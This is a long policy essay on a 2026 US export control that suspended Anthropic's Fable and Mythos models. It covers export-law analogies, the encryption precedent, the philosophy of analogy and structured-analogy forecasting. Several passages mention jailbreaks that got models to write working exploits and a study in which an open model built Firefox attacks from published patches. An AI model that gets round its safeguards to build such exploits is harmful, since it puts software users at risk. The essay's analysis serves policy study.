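Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain how. Sacks was more specific, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

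Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government held every company to this standard.

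Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its account is detailed enough for others to check, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said the government assesses models at that centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. Still, officials had reason to be nervous about any gap in Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic had said the underlying model could hack better than nearly all human experts.

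Critics suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. He adds that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that the military had been right to drop Anthropic. The digital rights group EFF called the order a further step in the administration's "war on Anthropic", but acknowledged that it might just have been a misguided security measure.

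In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record behind those measures "slim". The ruling makes it easier to believe that the export controls were also retaliation, but it concerned a different department and decision. The warning about Fable came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to want Anthropic's main product switched off. Commerce also lifted the controls quickly, which would be odd if it had wanted to do lasting damage.

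### Eighteen days

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. It also reported that officials had worried about an earlier partner with close links to China, said to be a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained blocked.

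The partial release looked much more like ordinary dual-use control than the original order did, because it depended on who the customer was. It also meant that officials decided, organisation by organisation, who could use a company's product.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

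### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chips reaching particular Chinese customers, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

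The letter cited two powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That power is hard to apply to someone like a lawyer in Toronto. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Four House members from both parties asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for identifying such technologies. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

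Neither power applies without an export or similar transfer. One of Anthropic's customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada. If one of them asked Fable to shorten a lease, the request would travel to a data centre and the model's reply would travel back. The employee would never see the model's weights or source code. Lawyers have compared this exchange with several that the export rules already cover.

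| Letting a foreigner use Fable is like | Treatment of the familiar case | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| handing over source code | An export, even if both people are in Ohio | Commerce |
| letting someone run object code | Not a deemed export inside the United States | Anthropic |
| renting out cloud computing | A service outside the rules | Anthropic |
| letting someone copy the model through its answers | Unsettled | Commerce, if copying is a real danger |
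| answering an engineering question by phone | An export if the answer contains controlled technical information | Commerce for a few answers, Anthropic for most |

The deemed-export rule fits source code best. A foreign engineer who receives controlled source code can read how the program works, change it and take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that BIS has traditionally used "release", the rule's key term, to mean this kind of handover. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that "potential access" is not one. By that standard, the essay argues, it is "a considerable stretch" to call Fable's answers a release of Fable.

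The comparison works much better for Anthropic's foreign engineers, since some of them handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would shut out foreign researchers, including some whom Anthropic might need to fix the safeguards, without affecting ordinary customers.

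The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign employee in Ohio may therefore use a program even if her employer needs a licence to show her its source code. A Fable user in Ohio gets less than that employee, who at least has a copy of the program. This comparison helps Anthropic less outside the United States, where sending someone a controlled program is an export whether it is source code or object code. Anthropic can reply that it sends no program.

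**Cloud computing.** BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

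Commerce could answer that a cloud customer usually runs its own program on a rented machine, whereas a Fable customer uses the ability that officials fear. That difference matters for security, but it matters less under the existing rules, which depend on what the customer receives, not on how useful the service is. When BIS wanted to control remote use of chips in November, it required a licence to ship the chips, which do cross borders.

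A rival can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay predicted that Commerce would argue that access to a model therefore amounts to release. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because its launch announcement warned that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities and described a classifier meant to stop it.

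The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts object code. This is a good reply under the current text, though BIS could write a different rule for models if distillation became cheap enough. Distillation also requires a very large number of questions, so a limit on suspicious accounts would address it, whereas the June order applied equally to the Canadian with one lease.

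Under US export law, an American engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign client over the phone has exported it. Rozenshtein suggests that some of Fable's answers might also count as exports, because the rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. On this theory, a working exploit that Fable wrote for an unpatched flaw could be an export, but a lease it shortened could not.

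This seems to be Commerce's best argument, but it fits the letter badly. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention their answers or name any controlled item they would help build. The dangerous answers also did not exist yet, so access to them was only potential. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the fact in dispute over Amazon's jailbreak.

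According to the Harvard essay, the government's other powers were no better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers. Commerce could also have added the models to its control list, and Mayer Brown points to a holding category for new technologies. Listing the models would have required officials to say publicly which technical features worried them, and the controls would have applied to any model with those features.

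### Speech, encryption and defence

Outside the law reviews, people argued about what kind of thing the government had restricted. EFF, which had fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, said code was still speech and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear standards. The letter had the faults that the Ninth Circuit found in Bernstein's case over the encryption rules. It set no deadline for a decision, and it left Anthropic rather than the government to go to court.

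The speech argument is weaker when applied to Anthropic's conduct. Bernstein wanted to publish his code for others to read, while Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells the use of them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. EFF itself accepts that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

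Commerce also did not have to deal with copies of Fable spreading faster than officials could act, the problem that made software controls look futile in the encryption fight. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that people everywhere can use the technology while it stays in one place, unlike a program that they download and copy. Anthropic switched off Fable worldwide in an evening, which nobody could have done to PGP. A model with published weights is closer to PGP because developers lose control once the weights are out, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

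Switching a service off for everyone is easier than deciding who may use it. Reddie expects access controls to turn companies into gatekeepers that monitor their customers and judge their intentions. The encryption precedent also still has some relevance, because foreign users may be able to get the same capability elsewhere. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit, a foreign spy whom Commerce had cut off from Fable could have used Kimi instead. Commerce's usual rules on dual-use goods allow an exporter to argue that buyers can get the equivalent abroad, and the four House members asked Lutnick whether publicly available models had the same capability. Anthropic's tests showed this only for the flaws in Amazon's report, not for everything Mythos 5 could do.

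Security professionals compared the models to repair tools. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. It had more than 80 signatures when Reuters reported it on 15 June and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes the letter's complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

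Some of the signatories came from companies that wanted the models back, but their argument has a good precedent in Commerce's 2015 draft rule on hacking tools, which would have restricted defenders too. A model's developer also often cannot tell whether the person asking owns the code. The same answer from Fable could be Sacks's "cyber weapon" or the signatories' repair tool, depending on who asked for it.

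### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government of exceeding its powers under the export-control act. A week later the order was no longer in force, so the case was no longer urgent. By early December no court appeared to have ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export.

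On 26 June, the day of Mythos 5's partial return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. It did not impose a licence requirement or send OpenAI a letter threatening prosecution, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive such a letter.

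The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the government was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, without legislation. On 30 October the government withheld all the records it had found, 30 records on 60 pages according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld partly on the ground that it was classified.

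Critics say the result amounts to licensing. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the June order implicitly threatened every other developer. He adds that, because the criteria are secret, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, though he gives no evidence that this has happened. Conner, whose think tank usually sides with the Democrats, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have acted similarly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the June decision "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it came after the release and followed no agreed test.

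The executive order's text is the best evidence for the administration's view that the framework is voluntary. Developers do not have to apply for anything, and since 30 June neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 has needed a licence. But when a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler, the head of the export-control office, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That gives developers a strong reason to volunteer.

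Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company complained that Lutnick had used the power without a statute setting out when and how to do so.

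## Can we test whether an analogy fits?

Every comparison lawyers offered in the Fable dispute was accurate in some respect. Choosing among them requires a reason to give one respect more weight than another, and philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have all proposed ways to find such a reason.

### Everything resembles everything else

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. A phone and a glacier, for example, are both smaller than the moon and older than tomorrow's newspaper, and the list of such properties is endless. People find some things more alike than others because they have a purpose in mind. Goodman observed that at an airport, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the suitcases, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them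 and where they are going. Once a speaker names the property two things share, calling them "similar" adds no information.

Goodman thought this made similarity nearly useless to science. Psychologists have since had some success predicting which things people will judge alike, but a predictable judgement can still be a bad basis for a law. Similarly, a pilot would be wrong to sort luggage by colour, because colour doesn't affect whether the plane can take off.

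The reference class problem is much the same difficulty in numerical form. The planner in the scooter example could forecast 20 injuries or 120, depending on the reference class. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. His answer is that a probability is always relative to some condition. On this view, there is one chance of injury given that scooters behave like bicycles and another given that they behave like mopeds, but no single true probability independent of such conditions. That resolves a philosophical puzzle, but the planner still needs a forecast to decide how many hospital beds to pay for.

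The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. This suits insurers, who have records on millions of drivers. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, likewise argue that the problem of choosing a class is easier for anyone making a great many predictions at once, though it remains hard for a single case. A government asking whether controls on AI models will hold faces a single case, and the few past cases it could group with AI are very different from one another.

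### Looking for the cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the more similarities, the stronger the analogy" among the usual textbook guidelines, but reports that nobody has turned such guidelines into an acceptable rule. Counting similarities is unreliable because some of them are irrelevant. For example, if swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C. The same reasoning holds for lines of the same length. But nobody would conclude that lines of one length gather in flocks because swans of one colour do.

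Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set stricter conditions in 1966. The source and target must share observable features, which Hesse called a material analogy. Those features must be causally connected to whatever the argument predicts. And no essential property or cause in the source may turn out to be missing from the target.

In the 1970s, the National Security Agency hoped to control ciphers like atomic secrets. That analogy meets the first of these conditions, because both are technical knowledge that scientists produce and enemies want. It fits much less well on causes, since controls on nuclear weapons also relied on guarding uranium and plutonium.

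Hesse's conditions rule out some good arguments too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction.

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory ranks analogies by how well whole systems of relations match and gives little weight to surface features. It can help legislators who compare things by appearance, but it is less reliable as a test of truth. Ciphers and atomic secrets matched very well by this standard, because in both cases scientists make discoveries, publication helps an enemy, and the government therefore restrains the scientists. The encyclopedia gives a clearer counterexample, the argument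 that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but life was more likely on the warmer Mars because cold hinders life.

Paul Bartha's account (2010) sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. The person making the argument must state how the known features are connected to the conclusion in the source, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. A difference is critical only if it affects that connection, so the others can be ignored.

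Bartha's test works well on the argument that a phone's password deserves the same protection as a safe's combination. The result depends on why the police can't force a suspect to reveal the combination. If the reason is that revealing it discloses the contents of the suspect's mind, the same is true of a password, and it doesn't matter that police can drill a safe but may be unable to break encryption. If the reason is that the rule barely hinders the police, who can open the safe anyway, that difference is critical and the analogy fails. The test can't establish which reason is right, but it shows that people arguing over whether phones are like safes often disagree about what the rule on safes is for.

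In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), John Norton doubts that any general set of conditions can settle whether an analogy fits, because each new condition leaves something to intuition and philosophers endlessly add another. On this view, an analogical argument is good if some fact about the world covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part and inferred that they were mountains. He was right because sunlight reaches high ground first on the moon, as it does on earth. The moon's dark plains also looked like seas, but nothing about how water behaves implied that the moon had any.

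The encyclopedia objects that Norton's theory gives no guidance when nobody yet knows the covering fact. This is usually the case with new technology. Still, Bartha and Norton would give a legislator much the same task, which is to find out why a rule worked in the earlier case and check whether that cause is present in the new one.

### What lawyers make of analogy

Judges have to decide cases before anyone has finished that research, and legal scholars disagree about whether analogy helps them. Cass Sunstein defended it in a 1993 article, *On Analogical Reasoning*, arguing that judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that one case resembles another and should come out the same way. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorised agreement", the same kind of agreement that lies behind statements on ethical AI. Analogy also pushes judges to be consistent, because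 a judge who treats two similar cases differently has to explain the difference.

Richard Posner, a scholar and for many years a federal appeals judge, thought judges should read earlier cases for the considerations they raise, but then weigh a rule's consequences rather than rely on the comparison. Natural gas law shows the danger he had in mind. In 1889 Pennsylvania's highest court likened gas to wild animals because both can wander off a person's land. A hunter owns the animal he catches, so by analogy landowners owned whatever gas they could pump. They drilled as fast as they could, before their neighbours emptied the reservoir, and wasted a great deal of gas until states limited drilling. The court might have foreseen this if it had asked how owners would behave.

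Posner's advice assumes judges can find out what a rule will do. When a technology is new, they mostly can't, but Sunstein's more modest method at least keeps their guesses consistent with existing law in other areas.

Scott Brewer's *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996) offers a way to check a legal analogy. The judge works out the rule that the comparison implies, tests it against other cases and the reasons for having it, adjusts it if necessary, and only then applies it. When the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, the implied rule was roughly that a notation is expression even if only trained people can read it. That rule gives sensible results for algebra but doubtful ones for a file that no person reads and that only tells a 3D printer how to make a gun. A narrower rule, covering notation that people use to communicate with one another, protects the cipher Daniel Bernstein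 wanted to publish and leaves open whether the gun files are protected. Krause's 2026 opinion for the Third Circuit is close to this. Stating the rule makes an analogy easier to criticise, as Brewer intended, but it can also commit a court to results in cases it has never considered. Sunstein would rather judges left some of the rule unstated.

Sometimes none of the available analogies fits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) compares autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person selecting each one, with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Unlike autonomous weapons, ordinary weapons take no independent action, and human combatants can learn the laws of war and go to prison for breaking them. The rules on child soldiers exist largely to protect the children, and a machine needs no such protection. A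 shorter article in Just Security, which makes the same argument, suggests that animals may be the closest match. In the Second World War, armies trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Like an autonomous weapon, a dog acts on its own but cannot be guilty of a crime. But there is hardly any written law on animal combatants, so this analogy provides almost no rules for autonomous weapons.

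Crootof accepts that analogies help extend existing law to new technology, but concludes that autonomous weapons need new law to supplement it. This conclusion is persuasive on responsibility for war crimes, where each of the four comparisons leads to a wrong answer or none, but less persuasive if applied to every question. Many states already have to review new weapons for legality before using them, and an autonomous weapon is a weapon for that purpose. An analogy that doesn't fit a technology as a whole may therefore still be right for one rule.

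### Publishing AI research and reporting software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared a flood of fake news and reviews. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who had built their own copy of GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

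Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison suited either side and listed what determines whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it, so publication most helps those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain more if they learn something new, a good defence exists, and that defence is easy to spread.

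Software flaws do well on this list. A maker can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields do worse. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the weakness in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused Blaze of being irresponsible. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would be worse still, because it would help someone build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

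Shevlane and Dafoe considered much AI research closer to the locks than to the software, because AI often exploits habits that people cannot easily change. For example, criminals once stole money over the phone by imitating a chief executive's voice. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can change. Software that detects fakes offers some protection, but attackers can train against it, and using it on the phone might mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

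OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, but that is weak evidence about later and far more capable models. AI can now find flaws in software, and those flaws can be patched, so the software analogy fits this kind of misuse better than it did in 2019. But patches have become less safe to publish. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who repeats Shevlane and Dafoe's exercise now has to ask how fast patches reach users, which was one of the reassuring parts in 2020.

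### How much does one release add?

A policymaker can also skip the analogy and ask what difference a decision would make. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose this for models with downloadable weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology.

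*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out the method's six steps. The table applies them to the attack on Firefox.

| Step | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal of modest skill steals passwords from people who load a web page |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled hackers already study published fixes to find the flaws behind them |
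| Assess existing defences | Updates, which work once they arrive |
| Show what the release adds | An attack for about $1,000, with no company able to cut the attacker off |
| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla can send fixes out sooner, but organisations that update slowly stay exposed |
| State what is uncertain | The evidence comes from an experiment, so it does not show how many criminals would do this |

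Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that existing studies mostly covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions, which helps explain why experts disagreed. They judged the research too thin to measure the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or bioweapons. The evidence on cyberattacks is better now. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its safeguards.

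The method's weak point is the choice of baseline. Almost any new release adds little compared with the open model that came out a few months earlier, but a long series of small additions can add up to a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated this, and thought a researcher should ignore the fact that somebody else will soon publish the same thing and ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is good advice for a profession that can agree on common rules, but it is less useful to one government deciding whether to restrain its own companies while foreign ones carry on.

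### Controls on encryption failed, so controls on AI will fail

People who oppose controls on AI models often argue that export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s. "Failed" can mean that strong encryption spread abroad despite the rules, or that the government gave up most of them in 2000. The table lists the causes of both and shows whether each is present in AI. A hosted model, such as Fable, stays on its developer's computers, while anyone can copy the weights of a downloadable one.

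| What undermined the encryption controls | Hosted models | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies crossed borders easily | No, unless someone steals the weights or copies the model through its answers | Yes, after release |
| Foreigners had equivalent products | Only after some months | Yes, for the current American ones |
| One programmer with a computer could write the product | No | No |
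| Volunteers wrote it, so there was no company to regulate | No | Only after release |
| Controls cost a big industry sales | Yes | Yes, but less, since the weights are usually free |
| Courts might treat the rules as censorship | Weak argument | Stronger argument, undecided |
| The product mainly protected its user | Only partly | Only partly |

The clearest difference is that Anthropic could switch Fable off, while nobody could recall the copies of PGP. A program can spread even without foreign rivals or a lobbying industry behind it. Courts ruled against the man who posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, but copies stayed easy to find. Downloadable model weights are similarly hard to recall.

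Foreign availability takes more work to check. By 1999 a foreign customer who could not buy American encryption lost almost nothing. For AI, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major downloadable model with the first publicly available closed model that had the same score on a common index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, matched a closed model that was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because the closed model was older and Kimi's score had not changed. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

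Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but the lag in hacking ability at six to seven. GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model for hacking in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private ones may be the better guide. Epoch's hacking figure is the relevant one for a control meant to stop cyberattacks.

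Blocking foreigners from the best hosted model would therefore delay their access to its abilities by about three to seven months, after which they could download a rough equivalent with weaker safeguards. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic ran that program voluntarily, without an export control, but it shows that delay can be useful.

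A ban on publishing American weights would not have denied foreigners Ergo's capabilities, since they could already download Kimi, a better model. A ban would achieve more if an American company planned to publish a frontier model, because no equivalent would exist for a few months. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. Mozilla, which favours open models, does not explain the decision in its summary.

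The encryption controls also had no equivalent of the chip controls. Diffie and Hellman needed no scarce equipment to invent public-key cryptography, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips that governments can count. If chip controls slow Chinese developers, the lag will grow and controls on hosted models will gain more time. But running a finished model takes much less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

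The encryption precedent looks stronger on the second meaning of failure, that the government will give way. Controls on hosted models cost companies money from the first day. Those on Fable drew protests within days and lasted only 18 days, though Anthropic's improved safeguards may explain their removal better than the pressure does. But officials have a better reason to keep these controls than they had with encryption. Freeing encryption mostly hindered police and spies who wanted to read other people's messages, while a model that is good at hacking can hurt people who never used it.

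So the argument holds for weights that are already public and for American bans on publishing models that foreigners can already match. For hosted models, the record supports a narrower claim, that controls will be expensive and unpopular and will mostly buy time. Even this claim rests on one precedent. Hatz reports that scholars who draw lessons from nuclear history have the same worry, which they call the "n=1 problem". With a single case, nobody can be sure which causes were necessary. The table includes every plausible cause of the 1990s reversal, and some may have made no difference.

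### Where the dispute is about values

Two people could accept every entry in that table and still disagree about controlling hosted models. One thinks a few months' protection for hospitals is worth letting officials decide who may use a company's product, while the other thinks no such delay justifies giving officials that power in secret. Better figures on the open-weight lag might change either view a little, but the two disagree mostly because they care about different things.

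Marginal risk also doesn't settle what to do while the answer is unknown. In the meantime, whichever side has the burden of proof loses, whether that is the government or the developer. Which side should have it depends on whether it is worse to release something dangerous or to suppress something harmless. Estimating how likely each mistake is doesn't settle how bad it would be.

Suppose everyone agrees that an edit to wheat removed a few letters of DNA and that a breeder could have produced the same plant by chance. Someone who cares about how the wheat affects the people who eat it will group it with conventional wheat. An organic farmer who cares about how food is made may group it with GMOs, and a DNA test won't change the farmer's mind, because the farmer's concern is the method used to make the wheat.

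Brewer's method still has some use here. If the farmer's rule is that nobody should alter a crop's genes artificially, it also rules out the many varieties that breeders created with radiation, some of which organic growers in Europe have planted for years. The farmer could give those varieties up, or change the rule to allow methods with a long history, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2018. Or the farmer could say that customers pay for organic bread because they don't want gene editing in it, whatever they think of radiation. Parliament can weigh that preference against what other people want, but no test of the analogy will show that it is wrong.

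## Do people who use analogies carefully forecast better?

People use analogies both to argue about values and to predict outcomes, such as what a railway will cost or whether a government will back down. Researchers can check the predictions against what happened, but past events can't settle a dispute about values.

Many such analogies are careless. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a Welsh oil port. They thought it was the most comparable site and did not look for others. In 1986 two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been open long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), who retell the case in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*,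 suspect that most people stop searching once they find one analogy that supports their forecast.

### Structured analogies

In Green and Armstrong's method, experts supply the analogies and an administrator uses them to make the forecast. The administrator writes a short, neutral description of a conflict and a list of ways it could end. Each expert names as many similar conflicts as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and marks which of the listed endings is closest to how it turned out. The administrator then forecasts the ending marked for the expert's top-rated case.

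In one example, a telephone company makes a hostile bid for a rival. The expert lists a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank's buyer succeeded at about its initial offer price, so the forecast is that the telephone company will too, even if the expert, on reflection, expects a different outcome.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, which they disguised so that experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and two countries at odds over a dam. Each had three to six possible endings.

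| How the forecast was made | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 94 | 42% |
| The ending of the top-rated analogy | 97 | 46% |
| The same rule, where the expert had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Green and Armstrong's 2007 journal version gives the same main figures. The rule beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, all but the nurses' dispute. In 22 cases experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Long experience of managing conflicts did not improve accuracy. Combining all of an expert's analogies, which gave 39 to 40 percent accuracy, was no better than using only the closest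 one.

These results are encouraging but tentative. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60 percent comes from 23 forecasts in one of several subgroups. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They also counted experts who could think of no analogies as unaided, so the method's score comes only from people who knew of comparable cases. Even with the method, forecasts were right only 46 percent of the time.

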